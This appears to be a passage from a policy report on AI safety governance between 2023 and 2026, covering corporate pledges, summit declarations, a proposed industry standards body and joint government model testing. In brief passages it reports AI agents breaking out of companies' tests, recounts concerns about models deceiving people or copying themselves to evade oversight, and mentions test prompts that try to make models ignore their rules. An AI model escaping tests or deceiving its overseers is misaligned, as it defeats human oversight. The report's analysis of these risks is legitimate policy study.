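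Anthropic's decision to drop the rule fits less well with the idea that moral conviction makes a party keep its word, because Anthropic gave the danger of catastrophe as its reason. A developer can have a moral reason to support a pause, such as preventing disaster, and still abandon it after deciding that pausing while its rivals continue won't prevent disaster. A developer that thought it had no right to expose strangers to such a risk would still have a moral reason to pause alone, because its model would put them in the same danger whatever its rivals did.

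Critics said the larger problem was that any company can justify continuing by pointing to a rival that is moving ahead, which gives other companies the same reason to continue. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed points at which the company had to stop, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But each company defines its own thresholds, so it could probably revise them and say that it had complied.

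Although a written promise was apparently not enough to guarantee restraint at Anthropic, the company's next step was consistent with its explanation. In September Amodei asked for a slowdown that would bind every American frontier developer, so that no company would have to stop alone. Whether he would accept such a costly rule in practice is still untested, because the Accord didn't include one. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced in the week of the signing that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, though the Accord didn't require this.

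### A standards body run by the developers

A developer that does not want to stop alone needs some assurance about what the others will do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to provide it through a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Hassabis, who proposed in July 2026 that an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, should test the most powerful systems before release.

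The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If it opens in 2027, the Accord's signatories will have hired auditors before it can certify any. Its standards could also guide auditors under state laws like the one proposed in Illinois.

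Three of the new body's founders also helped start an earlier one, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created it in 2023 to advance safety research, work out best practices and share information, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. The new body would have a harder job, because it would certify auditors and sometimes have to refuse them.

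The authority is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Firms take this seriously because federal law requires almost anyone who sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they went ahead without it. Nobody has announced what powers the authority would have over a member that broke its rules. At present, a developer could still release its model after being expelled.

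Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed the White House commitments in 2023. He objects to letting a few dominant companies decide who writes the rules and whose interests those rules protect. A $5 million test would be a small expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business, even if the engineers who designed it thought only about safety.

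Some critics object more broadly to companies policing themselves at all. Khan calls earlier self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", saying that social media firms promised to regulate themselves and then caused innumerable harms. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, criticised the Accord for letting firms define safety on their own terms without consequences for a breach. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

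Defenders of the Accord can reply that a good law was not available in autumn 2026, because the president opposed new rules and Congress was divided. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the document a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The companies also know more than legislators about how their models fail, and governments can turn the Accord's measures into law later. The failed plan for federal oversight suggests that at least some of the companies wanted more than self-policing, even if they also hoped it would restrain their rivals.

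This reply justifies a voluntary system for now, but it doesn't show that one will work when compliance becomes expensive. The grades from 2025 suggest that companies do the visible and affordable parts of what they promise and are much less reliable about the rest. The planned authority would need a way to make expulsion harm a developer's business. Hospitals and banks could refuse to buy from a developer that had lost its membership, insurers could charge it more, and a government could require membership in its own contracts without passing a new law.

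## What governments have agreed on AI safety

Companies have set their own limits for intolerable risk partly because governments have not set any. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would look for common limits, which would mark the point at which a model's risks become severe. They also wanted to make their tests compatible so that one country could use another's results. By December 2026, governments had run several tests together but had not agreed on any limit.

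A threshold means little without an agreed test. Suppose two countries decide that a model is dangerous if it succeeds at a certain cyberattack more than half the time. Testers in the first country give the model one attempt per trial, and it succeeds in 20% of trials. Testers in the second give it ten attempts per trial and count the trial as a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the model succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The second country therefore considers the model dangerous and the first does not, even though they use the same threshold.

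### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they agreed to study the risks together and meet again. Each country remained free to respond in its own way, and the declaration mentions safety tests only as something national policies might include.

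The signatories had different harms in mind. In London that week, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued that when a faulty algorithm cuts off an old man's health care, the threat is existential for him. China's deputy science minister, Wu Zhaohui, stressed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before and after release.

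Ministers at the Seoul summit named two abilities that could make an AI system a severe risk. It could help people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not specify how much help or evasion would be too much, but they planned to work that out with companies and researchers and have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. China attended the meeting but did not sign their statement.

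The Paris summit of February 2025 had other priorities. Participants wanted to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, and make AI sustainable, according to the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025). They also welcomed new observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and energy. In the statement, "safe" became one of several adjectives for good AI, alongside "open" and "inclusive", and the proposals on severe risk did not appear.

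China and India were among the 61 countries that signed the Paris summit's declaration on AI, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* gives the number as 58. Late signatures, which the French presidency expected, may explain the difference.

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris text, for nearly opposite reasons. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, though the United States did not immediately explain why it had not signed, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. A British spokesperson told them that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text offered too little practical clarity and did not deal properly with national security.

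The United States and Britain were signatories again in February 2026, when 86 countries, including China, endorsed the declaration from India's summit in New Delhi. The declaration concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries, and its proposals are voluntary. On safety, it recognises the importance of secure systems and industry-led measures. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it didn't propose any. The declaration had roughly three times as many signatories as the one in Seoul, but it didn't include Seoul's thresholds.

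### The call of September 2026

Governments returned to thresholds in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a short statement during the UN General Assembly. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, the number of countries had reached 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

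The leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is more practical than anything in the Seoul statement because governments would have to meet when a threshold was crossed. But somebody would first have to choose the thresholds. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the leaders' statement doesn't specify any thresholds, create an agency or bind anyone.

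The statement also calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". This request is addressed to companies, although the word "mandatory" suggests a law. A government can therefore sign the statement whether it wants a licensing system or would be satisfied if companies made testing compulsory for their own staff.

The signatories had several purposes. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore wanted to protect his country's use of AI from cross-border risks, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Kenya and South Africa signed a text that also includes a request for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, so that poorer countries don't fall further behind. The new institution would give the UN a larger role, and Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of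 Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed the idea.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch. Only the American reason is clear. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly that week that his country rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. China's absence is harder to explain, because it says it wants the UN to lead on AI. It may not have wanted to join a Nordic initiative on verification while Xi Jinping was negotiating with Trump that week.

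### The Paris call and its two lists of signatories

President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some by video. The meeting followed up a discussion at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). It produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, which both governments and companies signed.

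Official sources differ on which countries signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

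Those three may have signed overnight, since the list was still being updated, according to the Canadian page. But the nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight others whose leaders took part in the meeting, so an official may have copied the attendance list. The Dutch list also leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, and there is no obvious reason an update would remove it. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the first signatories, which supports the Dutch list. It is safest to count six countries as certain and three as probable.

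The two versions also differ by one important word. In the Canadian version, participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version adds "verification", as does the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The time stamps suggest that Canada published about an hour before France, so its officials may have used an earlier draft. A treaty on AI would need verification most, because each side would want to check what the other was doing, but none of the specific commitments that follow sets up a way to do it.

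The signatories made several firm promises. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish their nonsensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns.

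Other clauses are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence also includes the qualifier "as appropriate". Governments will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, and what it might cover. The text does not use the word "threshold", although seven weeks earlier five of the six countries on the Canadian list had signed a statement that relied on it.

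The signatories promise to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This could matter a great deal where an authority has recognised a demanding standard, but it requires nothing of developers where the authority has recognised none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The American government, whose authorities would have to recognise a standard for them at home, did not, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was at the meeting.

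China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that among the participants, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position is compatible with common tests, but much less so with common thresholds.

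### Security of supply draws a different group

Six days later, on 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is based on the idea that "economic security is fundamental to national security".

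The US and nine partners signed a supply chain accord declaring a common understanding of what they need to protect. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), this includes technology, components and knowledge, and the ports, power supplies and networks that the supply chains use. The signatories want to prevent the theft and smuggling of AI technology. They also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on security and resilience.

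None of the six confirmed signatories of the Paris call signed in San Francisco. Only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the September call at its launch. The table shows which texts five large countries have chosen.

| Country | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | September 2026 call, at launch | Paris call 2026 | San Francisco 2026 |
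|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | On one official list | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Whether the United States signs a text depends partly on the text's purpose. Under President Biden, it signed two about severe risks. Under President Trump, it has signed one about spreading AI's benefits and one about protecting AI's supply, but has stayed out of those that propose oversight. India has followed the same course since early 2026. Governments also consider who is hosting and who else will take part.

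A government can join both groups, since it can want both to test dangerous models and to stop rivals from getting the chips to build them. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco text the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Signing would put the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, on all three lists from the autumn.

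The San Francisco Declaration is about supply, but it has also been read as a text about safety. In *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), the Emirati newspaper The National took it as a reminder that AI cannot be left to companies and markets alone. The newspaper discussed it alongside a declaration on protecting children from untested models, which the United Arab Emirates had signed in Paris the week before. The San Francisco signatories, however, wrote about protecting private investment and a level playing field. The Chinese government saw the San Francisco text as aimed at China. Asked about it, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed groupings.

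### A network that dropped the word "safety"

Officials who test models have cooperated more steadily than leaders who sign declarations. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, eleven governments, counting the EU as one, agreed in Seoul that their new AI safety institutes would share information and research. Canada and Britain also arranged to exchange information about their work on standards for advanced AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

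The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Trump had won the American election two weeks earlier, so officials knew that the United States, the most powerful member, might soon want something different from the network.

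The AI safety institutes soon began dropping "safety" from their names. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped the word that June. In December 2025 the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

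Putting "measurement" in the network's new name was clever. By then some American officials associated "safety" with the Biden administration's policies, and "security" might have worried members who cared more about rights. An engineer can measure how often a model leaks personal data without saying whether the result matters for privacy, espionage or sales. The new name describes the network by a particular activity, the kind on which Sunstein thinks people with different theories can agree.

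The members ran three joint exercises in the network's first year.

| Exercise | Who led it | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | One large Meta model, on academic knowledge, accuracy about a supplied text, and use of several languages | Small differences in how testers run a test can change the result |
| Languages, early 2025 | Singapore | Two models with public weights, in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts | Safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm |
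| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Mostly how such tests should work, since the field was too new for firm scores |

The language exercise shows why governments need each other for this work. The testers examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English would also refuse it in Telugu or Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to persuade a model to ignore its rules. Both people and another AI model judged the answers. The AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others, so an institute that relied on it alone could have reported differences between languages that were partly due to the judge's errors. Few governments have enough qualified speakers of ten languages to discover this on their own.

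In the exercise on agents, the researchers were more interested in testing methods than in ranking the models. An agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them, so testers have to decide how many attempts it gets, which tools it may use, and whether to count a fraud it only partly completes. These choices could determine whether a model falls above or below a given threshold, and they are mundane enough for governments with very different politics to agree on.

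The common methods survived the first two renamings. The exercise on agents built directly on the two earlier exercises and took place after both Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes. American participation is less certain. The United States helped lead the pilot, but the published reports on the next two exercises list only the nine other members as participants. The United States still worked with Britain, and testers from both countries looked for weaknesses in OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2025.

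Governments may find it harder to publish test results than to run the tests. The Paris call asks its signatories to put results in a common format and a public repository, and it gives the network a role in making them comparable. But the American centre, which has access to more unreleased models than most, has not been allowed to publish its assessments since June 2026. A repository without those assessments would still help countries compare methods, but it would be much less useful to a government that wanted to know whether the newest American model was dangerous.

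The network has not required its members to act on each other's results. If Singapore's testers find that a model helps people make a nerve agent, Kenya does not have to act on the finding. Medicine and aircraft regulators have gone further and in many cases accept one another's inspections. They had decades of accidents to learn from and standards for what counted as a pass.

### China's proposals and its new organisation

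China is not a member of the network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research bodies launched a counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its name pairs safety with development, as Beijing's proposals generally do.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty, keep AI under human control, and give developing countries a larger voice. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs and forming ideological groups that hold back their technology. It also calls for a system of testing and assessment based on risk, which is close to what ministers at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit wanted. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. The United States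 and more than a hundred other countries had co-sponsored it.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China says AI should be a public good for all countries and warns that it could become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation is meant to help countries coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards, with the UN as the main channel for governance. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn.

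Many Western analysts see the Chinese organisation as a bid for influence. They think that basing it in a Chinese city could help steer members towards Chinese models, chips and standards, and give China a forum in which the United States has no veto. They also read "sovereignty" as protection for censorship, since a government that isn't accountable to other countries can call its control of information AI safety. The organisation's emphasis on development would attract governments that can't afford to train a frontier model and are tired of warnings about the dangers of such models.

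Both readings can be true. The United States also combines a public purpose with an advantage for its own companies. NIST, for example, promised that its programme for AI agents would strengthen American dominance. A minister in a poor country may join the Chinese organisation for its training and cheap computing, without accepting Beijing's view of sovereignty or worrying much about American influence. That support could last if the training and computing arrive.

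For the thresholds, it matters more whether Chinese and Western officials could use the same tests, and their language suggests they could. Official Chinese guidance on AI safety discusses loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as does the Paris call. China's framework also treats content that threatens political stability as a risk, but the two sides could share a test for weapons knowledge without accepting each other's lists of risks. Nobody has the job of writing that test, because there are two organisations and none of the most advanced AI powers belongs to both.

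### Why tests have gone further than thresholds

Between 2023 and 2026, governments went from agreeing that tests mattered to running some together. On thresholds, they first stated an intention with a deadline, then stopped mentioning the subject, and later asked for somebody to explore the idea. In Arthur Stein's terms, sharing a test format is mostly a matter of coordination, while a threshold gives countries a reason to cheat, because a country that accepts one may have to stop its best company from releasing a model while a rival country carries on.

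Scientific uncertainty has also made it difficult for governments to agree on thresholds. In 2025, testers were still learning how to get consistent results from repeated tests of the same agent, and a government could reasonably refuse to commit to a number that depended on how many attempts were made. Governments have still set thresholds at home. The EU uses 10^25 operations, and California defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths and the dollar value of the damage. Both can change their figures without other governments' agreement, which is probably one reason they were willing to set them.

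Outside the summits, governments have negotiated a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but contains no thresholds of severe risk. Its drafters could draw on decades of European human rights law, while negotiators of a treaty on catastrophic risk would have only the summit texts and the institutes' methods.

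### Do promises prepare treaties or replace them?

Supporters of non-binding texts on AI safety hope these will help governments negotiate a future treaty quickly, as earlier guidelines did for nuclear accidents. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what a country should report if radioactive material might cross a border. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. By September governments had adopted a binding convention on early notification, and it came into force in October. They moved quickly partly because experts had already worked out what a notification should contain.

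The convention requires countries to report accidents at reactors and several other kinds of facility, but lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A treaty on AI incidents would probably leave out military systems too.

The history of forest negotiations supports the opposite view. In 1992 governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro could not agree on a forest treaty, so they adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. More than thirty years of further meetings have produced no global forest treaty. The principles let governments report a result from the summit, and those that opposed a treaty could point to the continuing talks.

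Critics want enforcement or practical measures to back up the AI texts. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa quoted by Global News, had no objection to the content of the Paris call but said it could not work without regulators to follow it up. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call had no means of enforcement. After the 2025 summit, the Deccan Herald opinion piece *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* recalled that thousands of people died in cars before seat belts became mandatory. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who has his own proposal for limits on training, welcomed the speeches at the UN but wanted practical solutions.

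Each history is a single case, and Chernobyl had an effect that guidelines alone could not have had. Still, the two cases suggest that specific guidelines are easier to turn into a treaty. The nuclear guidelines specified what an official should put in a message to another government, so a treaty could make the same content mandatory. The forest principles balanced every country's right to use its trees against everyone's interest in keeping them, which left lawyers little to copy into a treaty.

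By that test, the institutes' methods are the most promising part of the AI record, followed by the promise to align on incident classification. Britain has said it will put AI high on the agenda of its G20 presidency in 2027. If the signatories of the Paris call write the classification that year, governments could turn it into law after a serious accident. Without it, they would first have to argue about what counts as serious, which the invented 72-hour rule left open, while the accident was still in the news.
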